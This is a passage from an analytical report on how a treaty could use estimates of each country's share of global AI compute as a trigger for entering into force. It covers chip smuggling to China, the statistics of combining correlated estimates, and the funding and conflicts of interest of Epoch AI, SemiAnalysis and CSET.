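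At the ratio of compute to price in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That amount, through one country alone, would be more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. It is more consistent with a total of several hundred thousand than with one of 50,000.

Epoch AI says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling. This caution is sensible because some of the servers may not contain AI chips. Also, imports are usually listed by country of origin and exports by the destination the exporter declared, so an ordinary shipment through Hong Kong could appear in only one set of statistics. Still, China's customs service has no obvious reason to invent imports from Malaysia.

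In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, about 0.4% of the gap in the trade data, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A minister explained that the authorities lacked proper records of who buys the chips in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). If Malaysia were asked to declare its compute under a treaty, the government might unintentionally give a wrong answer.

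Nanos and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run roughly 1.1 million of them. Blackwells do more computation per watt, and if most of the chips were Blackwells, the total could approach 2 million H100-equivalents. This is well above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis published its estimate in December 2026, and another year of smuggling may explain much of the difference. The estimate may also be the only one of the four that doesn't rely on CNAS, but SemiAnalysis sells its data to clients, so outsiders can't easily check this.

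### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia is best placed to know where its chips went, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that they had not gone to China. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said in May 2025, according to Fortune. His reasons were that the latest systems weigh nearly two tons and that customers monitor themselves.

The Megaspeed audit later that year made this harder to believe. Nvidia found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. It has since said that it accounted for "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses, and Huang said that it had "counted every one". Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how many it found in those warehouses. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies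 smuggling.

The answer matters a great deal to Epoch AI's first estimate. With the rough figures used above and a detection rate of 25%:

- if Nvidia is right and none of the missing chips went to China, the total falls from 612,000 to about 434,000
- if all 50,000 did, it rises to about 790,000

Nvidia could narrow that range by publishing its count. It has a commercial interest in selling more chips to China and avoiding stricter controls, so its assurance is less reliable than its audited revenue.

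Events in November 2026 weakened the company's account but did not settle the matter. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry and that Nvidia says it stopped selling to the firm in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the firm imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that date. Those chips could have come from other suppliers. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that no restricted chips reach China, but it doesn't show how many do.

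A much larger allegation is still untested. Grunewald writes that The Information, citing two people who know Megaspeed's founder, reported deals that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half the number of chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled through 2025. It is unclear how much these deals overlap with the Megaspeed case. If the report is accurate and Epoch AI didn't already know about most of the deals, either smuggling exceeds its median estimate or the public now knows about far more than a quarter of it.

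### Purchase records and CSET's part

Some researchers have looked for the buyers instead. An early example is *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 CSET report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu. They read public records of 2020 purchases by Chinese military units and state defence companies and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American firms.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used similar records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It separately traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) covers such purchases.

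These records are good evidence that particular institutions obtained particular chips, but they are useless for measuring a national stock. 56 chips are about one in 8,000 of those Epoch AI believes smugglers had brought in. Private companies don't publish tenders, and neither do government agencies that want to keep their purchases secret.

CSET does not appear to publish a count of any country's AI chips. Its chip research mostly covers supply chains, export controls and who gets access to the technology. Hanna Dohmen, a senior research analyst there, told MarketWatch (2026) that verifying who ends up using servers sold by companies like Supermicro "remains a challenge". CSET could help a treaty body choose definitions or review other organisations' methods, but of the three candidates named at the start, only Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis currently have numbers to contribute to an average.

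### Secret state facilities

There seems to be no public estimate of how many AI chips are in military or intelligence facilities in any country. The methods used to estimate smuggling don't help much here. Prosecutors in China or the United States are unlikely to indict their own government for running a secret data centre, so there are no known cases to divide by a detection rate.

A count based on production can still include chips that analysts cannot locate. If the Chinese army bought 50,000 Ascend chips from Huawei, an accurate estimate of Huawei's output would include them. Nvidia's revenue also includes chips that end up in classified American facilities. Analysts would not know who held these chips, but they need only the country to calculate a national share under a location rule.

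The method fails if the government also hides how it got the chips. It might have them made on secret production lines, buy smuggled ones, or keep them abroad. Large-scale secret production would be difficult because few factories can make advanced processors or the memory they need. But a modest amount could go unnoticed because estimates of Huawei's output already disagree.

A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be larger than the operating part of Horinger, but it would hold only about 5% of China's estimated stock and less than 0.5% of the world's. Even if analysts had counted none of its chips, the shortfall would be less than a tenth of the width of the smuggling interval, so they could not distinguish the site from ordinary error by comparing totals.

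An omission that small would affect entry into force only if the ratifying states were very close to the trigger. It would matter much more to a treaty that limited what each country could do with its chips, because 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place is enough to train a capable model. Finding such a site would take inspectors or intelligence agencies, and studies of treaty verification have tried to estimate how large a data centre a government could hide from them.

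## What averaging several estimates does for a treaty threshold

Suppose several analysts each estimate what share of the world's AI compute the ratifying states hold, and a treaty compares the average of their estimates with its trigger. Averaging helps when some estimates are too high and others too low. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a research review, recounts how Francis Galton found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the real weight. Averaging helps much less if the analysts make the same mistakes.

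### The averaging formula

The calculation uses the number of sources, n, and two other numbers. One is the standard deviation, σ, which is the typical size of one estimate's error. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends about 1.64σ on either side of the estimate. With a σ of 6 percentage points, an analyst who estimates the ratifiers' share at 82% would give an interval of about 72% to 92%.

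The correlation, ρ, measures how far the sources' errors go together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every source makes exactly the same error. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies this formula to panels of judges. Each source's error has a part that all the sources share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n sources divides the variance of the separate parts by n but leaves the shared variance unchanged.

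With three sources and a σ of 6 points:

- if the errors are unrelated, the variance is 36 ÷ 3 = 12, and the standard deviation of the average is 3.5 points
- if ρ is 0.7, the variance is 36 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 3) = 28.8, and the standard deviation is 5.4 points

If the sources are closely related, adding two more therefore reduces the typical error only from 6 points to 5.4. Using eight related sources, as OPEC does, would reduce it to 5.2, and no number of related sources could reduce it below 5.0.

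Averaging n related sources is as accurate as averaging n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] unrelated ones, which is 1.25 for the three related sources. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that the upper limits on what related sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

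Averaging does not reduce a bias that every source shares. Smuggled chips make up roughly 3% of the world's AI compute. If China has not ratified the treaty, and every analyst counts the chips smuggled there as still in ratifying states, the average overstates the ratifiers' share by about 3 percentage points, however many analysts there are.

### How much error election polls share

Nobody has measured σ or ρ for estimates of national shares of AI compute, because that would require knowing the true shares. Election polls are easier to study because their errors can be measured once the votes are counted. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compares 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level races.

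The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most pollsters' stated margins implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for only 73% of Senate polls. On average, the polls in a race shared an error of about 2 points. The researchers suggest that pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote.

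If the shared errors follow a bell curve, an average size of 2 points means a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. They would then account for roughly half of the total variance, so ρ would be about 0.5.

The correlation could well be higher for AI chips. Pollsters interview different voters, but analysts of AI compute often use one another's figures, and OPEC's sources consult each other before they publish. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods. A ρ of 0.7 is therefore a plausible guess.

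### Errors that cancel in a share

Some shared errors don't affect the trigger, because it depends on a share of the total. Suppose the ratifiers hold 16.4 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million, or 82%. If an analyst overestimates every country's compute by 10%, the ratifiers appear to hold 18.04 million out of 22 million, which is still 82%.

The errors cancel only partly if they affect some countries more than others. An analyst who assumes too low a price for Nvidia's chips will count too many of them, which raises China's total less than America's because China gets much of its compute from Huawei. If the ratifiers' total is 10% too high and everyone else's is correct, the ratifiers' apparent share is 18.04 ÷ 21.64, or 83.4%, which is only 1.4 points too high.

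Epoch AI warns readers about a similar effect when they compare companies. Suppose one company owns 30% of Nvidia's chips, another owns 20%, and the total is between 7 million and 13 million. The first has 2.1 to 3.9 million chips and the second 1.4 to 2.6 million. These ranges overlap, but the first has more whatever the total is.

When analysts miss smuggling, they count chips in the wrong country. This error is worse, but even it cancels out if both countries have ratified.

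These cancellations suggest that a σ of 6 points is rather high. Depending on the smuggling estimate, China's share ranges from about 7% to 13%, which corresponds to a σ of just under 2 points. A σ of 6 would be more realistic if the analysts also disagreed about Huawei's output or used different rules for assigning chips to countries.

### 82% against a trigger of 80%

If the United States and China were the only ratifiers, their combined share would be about 82% on Epoch AI's customs-based figures (72% and 10%). Suppose the 82% is the average of three sources, σ is 6 points, ρ is 0.7, and the trigger is 80%.

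The estimate is 2 points above the trigger, or 2 ÷ 5.4 = 0.37 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that gives a 64% chance that the true share is above 80%. The treaty would take effect with a roughly one-in-three chance that the ratifiers had not met its condition. This calculation also assumes that the average has no known bias and that nobody has other information about the share.

Suppose only the United States has ratified and the trigger is 60%. The estimate of 72% is 12 points, or 2.2 standard deviations, above the trigger, so the chance that the condition has really been met is about 99%.

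| Estimate above the trigger by | One source | Three related sources (ρ = 0.7) | Three unrelated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points | 63% | 64% | 72% |
| 5 points | 80% | 82% | 93% |
| 12 points | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Precision matters only when the estimate is near the trigger. At a distance of 12 points, one mediocre source is enough. At 2 points, adding two related sources raises the chance that the true share was above the trigger by one percentage point. Better measurement would help more. If σ were 2 points instead of 6, the three related sources would put that chance at 87%.

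Drafters can also avoid the problem by choosing a trigger that is far from the share any likely group of ratifiers would hold. On Epoch AI's figures, a group would have at least 72% of the world's AI compute if it included the United States and at most 28% if it didn't. A trigger of 50% would be more than 20 points from both, so meeting it would depend only on whether the United States had ratified, which can be checked without an analyst's estimate.

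A trigger of 80% would not ensure that both the United States and China join, because the United States and every other country except China together have about 90%. Drafters who want both countries could name them in the treaty. National shares may also change before the treaty is ready, and a gap that is wide today could close.

### Which mistake is worse

Laboratories face a similar problem when they test whether a product is within a legal limit. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), published by UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, explains why a simple acceptance criterion is not a valid decision rule on its own. International guidance from ISO/IEC (2012) is to set acceptance limits that balance the risk of passing items that should fail against the risk of failing items that should pass.

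A false pass binds states to the treaty while their competitors may still be free, and a false failure keeps the treaty from taking effect even though enough states have ratified it. To guard against a false pass, the treaty could require the lower bound of the estimate, not just the average, to reach 80%. If that bound is the bottom of a 90% interval, the average would have to be at least 80 + 1.64 × 5.4, or about 89%.

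The table shows how often each rule would bring the treaty into force.

| True share of the ratifiers | Average must reach 80% | Lower bound must reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 36% | 2% |
| 82% | 64% | 10% |
| 90% | 97% | 58% |

The lower-bound rule nearly eliminates false passes, but with a true share of 82%, it would keep a valid treaty out of force nine times in ten. If the treaty also fixes the margin of uncertainty in advance, the rule is equivalent to a trigger of 89%, and it would be more honest for states to negotiate over that number.

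### Mean, median and trimmed mean

A treaty also has to specify how to combine the estimates. The median is the middle estimate, or the average of the middle two. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest.

Wang and colleagues report that some forecasting studies found the mean more accurate than the median, others found the reverse, and one found no significant difference. Trimmed means did well when forecasts varied a lot. The simple average has proved hard to beat, even with methods that give better forecasters more weight. Those methods have to estimate the weights from past errors, and there is almost no record of these for national shares of AI compute.

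Since accuracy doesn't settle the choice, resistance to manipulation may matter more. One useful example is Libor, a benchmark interest rate that its administrators calculated as a trimmed mean of rates submitted by banks, some of which had a financial interest in the result. In 2012 an American regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) calculates how far a bank could move the rate.

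Banks could still manipulate a trimmed average. On 29 June 2012, seven banks submitted rates for three-month loans in Australian dollars, and the calculation dropped the highest and the lowest. If the lowest bank had instead matched the highest, the calculation would still have dropped its rate, but it would also have dropped the next-lowest rate, 3.99%, and included one of 4.03% in its place. The average of the five remaining rates would have risen by 0.04 ÷ 5, or 0.008 percentage points, and banks could profit from changes of that size.

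On average, one bank could move the Australian dollar rate, which had seven banks, more than six times as far as one bank could move Euribor, a similar European rate with 43. Using the median would have cut the effect by about a third.

### Adding and removing sources

The analysts would not be parties to the treaty, but states could try to change which analysts were on the list, as OPEC's ministers did. Suppose the trigger is 80%, five analysts put the ratifiers' share at 75%, 79%, 82%, 83% and 85%, and a government wants to keep the treaty out of force.

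| Change to the list | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Add a source that says 70% | 79.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| Remove the source that says 85% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Replace that source with one that says 75% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |

Adding one low source would block the treaty under the mean and the trimmed mean but not under the median. The median would be the same if the new source estimated 20% instead of 70%, because only the estimate's rank matters. But replacing an existing source with a low one would block the treaty under all three rules. A government that wanted the treaty in force could use the same methods with a high source.

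A state could also add a source that mostly repeats another. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, in H100-equivalents, are about 110,000 from the US Commerce Department (the middle of a range), 390,000 from Bernstein and 550,000 from SemiAnalysis, with a median of 390,000. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000, which relies heavily on SemiAnalysis, raises the median to 460,000. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how to combine experts' opinions when the experts share information. A treaty could handle the simplest cases by requiring sources to disclose where their figures come from and counting figures with the same origin once.

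Near-copies of existing sources would do more damage under the lower-bound rule. If the treaty's formula wrongly treated the sources as unrelated, the average would have to reach 85.7% with three sources but only 82.8% with twelve. Supporters could lower the required average by adding nine near-copies, without any new evidence. Opponents could propose an analyst who publishes very wide intervals, which would have the most effect if every source's own lower bound had to pass.

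A longer list makes the mean harder to move. Adding a source to a list of eight shifts the mean by one-ninth of the distance between the new estimate and the old mean, so moving the mean by 2 points would require an estimate 18 points from it. With a list of two, an estimate 6 points away would be enough. A long list of closely related sources therefore gives some protection against manipulation, even though it adds little accuracy.

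If Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis were the only sources, the choice between these rules would not matter, because two estimates always have the same mean and median, and a trimmed mean would discard both.

### Checking again next quarter

An official might check the ratifiers' share every quarter and bring the treaty into force the first time the average estimate reaches 80%. Repeated checks make a false pass more likely. If the true share stayed at 78%, the average would have a 36% chance of reaching 80% at each check, and an 83% chance of doing so at least once in four checks if the errors were unrelated from one quarter to the next.

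The errors in an average of several estimates would probably not be independent from one period to the next. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) re-examines a well-known set of airline passenger forecasts for 1953 and finds a correlation of about 0.54 between the combined forecast's error in one month and its error in the next. Subtracting half of the previous month's error reduced the average squared error by 31%. The forecasters could make that correction because they soon learned how many people had flown, whereas analysts of AI compute rarely learn the true figure.

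A treaty could require two passes in a row. The second reading would help, but less if errors carried over from the first. With a true share of 78%, the chance of two false passes would be 13% if the errors were unrelated, and about 21% if they carried over as strongly as in the airline data.

### The cost of old data

The compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, down from the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI found for 2023. If that rate held steady, the world's total stock would eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown faster since 2022, at about 3.3 times a year. The table shows how much of today's compute would be missing from an older count.

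| Age of the data | Missing if the stock grows 2.5 times a year | Missing if it grows 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 9% |
| 3 months | 20% | 26% |
| 6 months | 37% | 45% |
| 12 months | 60% | 70% |

Delays of three months are normal. When Epoch AI published these growth rates in October 2026, Nvidia's latest accounts covered the quarter that ended in July.

Old data do not affect a share if the new chips go to the same countries in the same proportions as the old ones. Suppose, though, that the ratifiers held 82% of the stock six months ago but received only 70% of the chips sold since then. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, their current share is:

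0.63 × 82% + 0.37 × 70% = 77.6%

The old figure would bring a treaty with an 80% trigger into force even though the ratifiers' share had since fallen below 80%. Averaging several estimates would not correct this, because analysts who use the same quarterly accounts produce estimates that are out of date by about the same amount.

Even if the treaty set one reference date for every country, the official would still have to decide how long to wait for revisions. In this example, waiting one month makes the share out of date by about 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.6 points that two extra related sources took off the typical error.

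## Who pays the analysts, and who trusts them

Analysts can share a funder as well as a data source. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest donor to both Epoch AI and CSET. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and technology companies, and in 2026 moved into investment funds.

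A government that wanted to reject an estimate would probably look first at who had paid for it, even though a funder's interests don't make an estimate wrong.

### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI is a tax-exempt American non-profit, and its *Our Funding* lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it has received. Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has supplied roughly 96% of the stated total. If it stopped funding Epoch AI, a treaty could lose one of its sources. Coefficient Giving also helps pay for the satellite evidence through a $2.74 million grant for the public database of data centres.

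Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, mostly on tests of AI models. None of its listed contracts with these companies is for counting chips. Its other clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, the EU's AI Office and the British government. Epoch AI doesn't disclose what it was paid for this work, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from companies whose chips it counts. This matters most for Google, a client that publishes little about its own chips.

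The group does not lobby or recommend policies, but it does describe what a policy would do, such as how many developers a compute threshold would affect. It calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good and says its staff disagree on the question.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. An earlier version of *Our Funding* disclosed this under the heading "Conflict of Interest", while the current version calls the shares part of a diversified portfolio. The conflict is probably small, because Epoch AI's chip counts rely mostly on accounts that Nvidia's shareholders have already read and so are unlikely to move Nvidia's share price much.

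Epoch AI introduced itself in 2022 with *Announcing Epoch*, a post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear a catastrophe caused by AI. Some American officials and commentators regard the movement as a lobby for AI regulation, so distrust of Epoch AI could come from Washington as well as Beijing. The careers of former staff don't entirely fit that view. In 2025 one of the founders, Tamay Besiroglu, left with two colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

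### The FrontierMath disclosure

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI made the funding public about six weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier.

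In *What is Epoch*, Epoch AI admitted that it made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding, and that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them.

The affair showed that Epoch AI had once signed a contract that kept an important fact from its readers, though it did not show that any score was false. A cloud company might similarly offer Epoch AI its true chip numbers on condition that the source stay secret. Epoch AI is now committed to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry", which would rule out such a deal. A treaty should require the same disclosure from every analyst before an estimate counts.

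### SemiAnalysis and its customers

SemiAnalysis is a private company that Dylan Patel founded in 2020. It expected revenue of more than $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*. Most of the money comes from reports and data that it sells to investment firms, start-ups and teams inside large technology companies, including Nvidia. Its newsletter has more than 250,000 subscribers, a minority of whom pay $500 a year. Even if one in ten paid, subscriptions would bring in only $12.5 million a year.

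SemiAnalysis's *Core Research* describes one of these products as for subscribers "putting capital to work". SemiAnalysis also offers clients forecasts of export controls and help finding companies before they go public. Such clients would pay a good deal to learn early that a treaty limiting AI compute was about to take effect.

Nvidia is a customer of SemiAnalysis, a subject of its research and a source of information. Patel told The Information, for *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published some of what it was about to announce. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised him on stage and showed results from SemiAnalysis's chip benchmark, which had rated Nvidia's chips highest. Patel points out that he published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's next chips several days later.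 That is some evidence of independence, but Nvidia can still withdraw his access, much as an oil ministry can stop taking an analyst's calls.

The benchmark runs on more than $50 million of hardware donated by CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others, according to 龙玥's article *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The hardware is worth more than twice the company's revenue for 2025. It is used to test chips rather than count them, but several of the donors are among the largest chip owners in any count.

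### SemiAnalysis as an investor

SemiAnalysis publishes stricter trading rules than the other two organisations. According to its *Compliance Polices*, staff need approval for every trade and face restrictions on hundreds of chip and AI securities. A qualified supervisor reviews research for institutional investors before it is published. The company does not belong to FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers, but says its research practices meet FINRA's standards. It gives no share ratings or price targets.

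These rules mainly cover what staff do with their own money. They do not mention the exchange-traded funds that SemiAnalysis has since helped launch through an exclusive partnership with Tema ETFs, an American fund company. One of them, which specialises in optical technology, added Anthropic as a top holding in July 2026, according to Tema ETFs.

The optical fund has already drawn criticism, according to TechNews's *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026), a Taiwanese report. In early June, SemiAnalysis predicted that mass production of a new optical technology for data centres would slip to 2028 or 2029, and shares in optical companies fell in Taiwan and the United States. SemiAnalysis launched the fund with Tema at the end of the month. Critics accused the firm of being both player and referee, since the fund could buy those shares at a lower price.

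Registering a new fund normally takes months, so SemiAnalysis very probably knew the fund was coming when it published the forecast. The timing doesn't prove manipulation, since the forecast may have been sincere and a delay of a few years doesn't make an industry a bad long-term investment.

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the American securities regulator, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). The fund claimed exemptions that private investment funds use when they raise money from a limited group or from wealthy investors. The notice doesn't show what the fund will buy.

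Two months later, SemiAnalysis bought Citrini Research, an investment research firm with about 260,000 subscribers (董静, in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*). Earlier that year, a Citrini report on AI and white-collar jobs had triggered a sell-off in software shares.

A treaty estimate could move markets too, because limits on AI compute would probably reduce demand for chips. Anyone with a stake in chip companies would gain if the ratifying states stayed below the trigger. Banks that submitted rates for Libor had a similar conflict of interest. A treaty that used SemiAnalysis should at least require the company to separate the people who prepare the estimate from those who run or advise the funds, and to publish the funds' holdings.

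### CSET and the American government

CSET is part of Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. It began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Two more grants in 2021 added about $47 million. By then, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

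CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top group, above $10 million. Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million. Apple, Microsoft and the defence contractor Leidos each gave less than $200,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Nvidia's small gift can hardly have bought influence, but it would look bad in a dispute over how many Nvidia chips a country had.

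CSET staff must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and may have to withdraw from a project. The register of these interests is internal, so a foreign government could not inspect it. CSET does not lobby or advocate policies, but its publications may assess "actions that would promote security interests", which a Chinese reader would take to mean American interests.

The careers of CSET's founders would support that reading. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence services' research agency. William Hannas had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology, and is still CSET's lead analyst, according to CSET's *Our Team*. Other founders came from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Former staff have gone to the National Security Council, Congress and the White House's science office.

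Saif Khan argued in CSET papers for export controls on chipmaking equipment sold to China and later joined the National Security Council. A Chinese official might reasonably see CSET as part of the system that decides which chips China may buy.

CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, had less hawkish motives. In 2019 it thought American security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and feared that this could make accidents and arms races more likely. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and cause harmful, premature regulation. Matheny's leadership was an important condition of the grant. He left for the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy still increased its funding.

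CSET would have no chip count to contribute, so these ties could not directly bias an average. They would matter more if CSET helped write the definitions or judged other analysts' methods, because both sides would need to trust it in those roles.

### Who already uses the figures

Federal Reserve staff used Epoch AI's list of computing clusters for a chart in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. In the chart's data for July 2025, the United States has 1,401 exaflops and China has 359, or about 69% and 18% of the total. The staff left China out of a second chart, of planned capacity to 2030, because they had too little information. Economists can work around such a gap, but a treaty's world total would have to include China.

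The EU's AI Office took technical advice from Epoch AI in 2026, and a British government research agency had the group study successive generations of AI chips. Neither job required the government to accept an estimate of its own national share. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, also draws on Epoch AI's data. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to the report's advisory panel. These experts comment on drafts and do not endorse every figure, but China's participation may be the closest it has come to accepting Epoch AI's work in an official setting.

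The official users CSET listed in 2021 were all American, including the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service. CSET's director at the time said policymakers abroad had also relied on its work, but the announcement names none of them.

Much of SemiAnalysis's authority comes from investors, who pay for its data and lose money if it is badly wrong, so they have a reason to check it. They may still miss some errors, because they care how many chips Nvidia will sell next year and much less whether the chips end up in Malaysia or China.

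### China's action against TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list. TechInsights is a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. It had helped reveal the inner workings of Huawei's AI chips and their reliance on foreign parts, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) notes that the listing came after the company published an examination of the Ascend 910C.

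MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, gave a single list of reasons for its action against TechInsights and several other foreign organisations, without specifying which applied to which. It accused them of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China", and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The list did not include false findings about Huawei's chips. OPEC delegates had likewise complained about the IEA's politics without naming a country whose output the agency had misjudged.

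The listing bars TechInsights from trading with China or making new investments there. It also bans people and organisations in China from doing business with the company or giving it data (Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list*, 2025). Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, lists nine TechInsights subsidiaries and gives no end date for the restrictions.

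The penalty would hurt an analyst of AI compute. TechInsights can still buy a Huawei chip outside China and take it apart, but analysts who estimate Huawei's output also rely on people in the supply chain, and those people now know that China may punish such contact. A ban of this kind can make estimates less accurate, even though it doesn't show that they were wrong. The case also suggests that a list of non-American analysts would not satisfy China, because TechInsights is Canadian.

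Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and CSET do not seem to have been listed in the same way. One reason may be that counting chips is less sensitive than showing what is inside them, though counting could become more sensitive if a treaty gave the count legal force.

### Chinese and other non-American estimates

Chinese officials and academics seem to have published little about the quality of the three organisations' chip counts, but the country's financial press is interested in SemiAnalysis. Wallstreetcn regularly reports on its research, and 董静 calls it essential reading for chip executives and institutional investors. Chinese investors evidently find its work useful, but the government has not agreed to be bound by it.

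China also has its own estimator, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that publishes white papers on computing power. In the early 2020s, these put China's share of the world total at about a third, just behind the American share. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which is separate from its database of chip owners, puts China's share of the AI compute added since 2022 at about 10%.

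The two shares measure different things, because CAICT counted ordinary servers and supercomputers as well as AI chips. The United States has also added a great deal of AI compute since then. Still, the choice of estimate could decide whether an 80% trigger in a treaty is met. The United States and China together had about two-thirds of the world's computing power by CAICT's count, and they have 82% of its AI compute by Epoch AI's.

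CAICT's estimate of Chinese compute would be close to a self-report, as would the US Commerce Department's estimate of American compute. Each would be an outside source only for the other country. A treaty could bar each country's institutions from contributing to the estimate for that country. That rule would seem fair, but it would exclude the analysts with the best access to information about China.

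The British research firm Omdia has estimated how many Nvidia chips individual companies buy, including about 230,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent in 2024. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has studied where cloud companies offer AI chips for rent, which shows where chips are available but not how many there are. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI to assess existing research. The panel could review a chip count, but someone else would have to produce it.

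Adding Omdia and CAICT to the list of sources would probably make the estimate more widely accepted, but would do less for its accuracy. Omdia's analysts in London would start from the same Nvidia accounts as analysts in San Francisco. CAICT could improve the estimate if it contributed production data from Huawei, which no foreign analyst has.

### Actual and perceived bias

The analysts' interests don't all favour the same result. Epoch AI, for example, has a donor that wants to reduce the risks of AI and might like to see a treaty take effect, but Epoch also owns chip shares, and a shareholder might prefer that the treaty didn't. To bias a trigger deliberately, an analyst would also have to know which countries were going to ratify, because overstating American compute helps the treaty take effect only if the United States has joined.

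Epoch AI's known errors look like ordinary mistakes, with no consistent direction. It undercounted Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which lowered the compute credited to American companies, and overcounted Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which raised it. But both errors involve companies that later disclosed their numbers, and nobody has a comparable test for Huawei or for smuggled chips.

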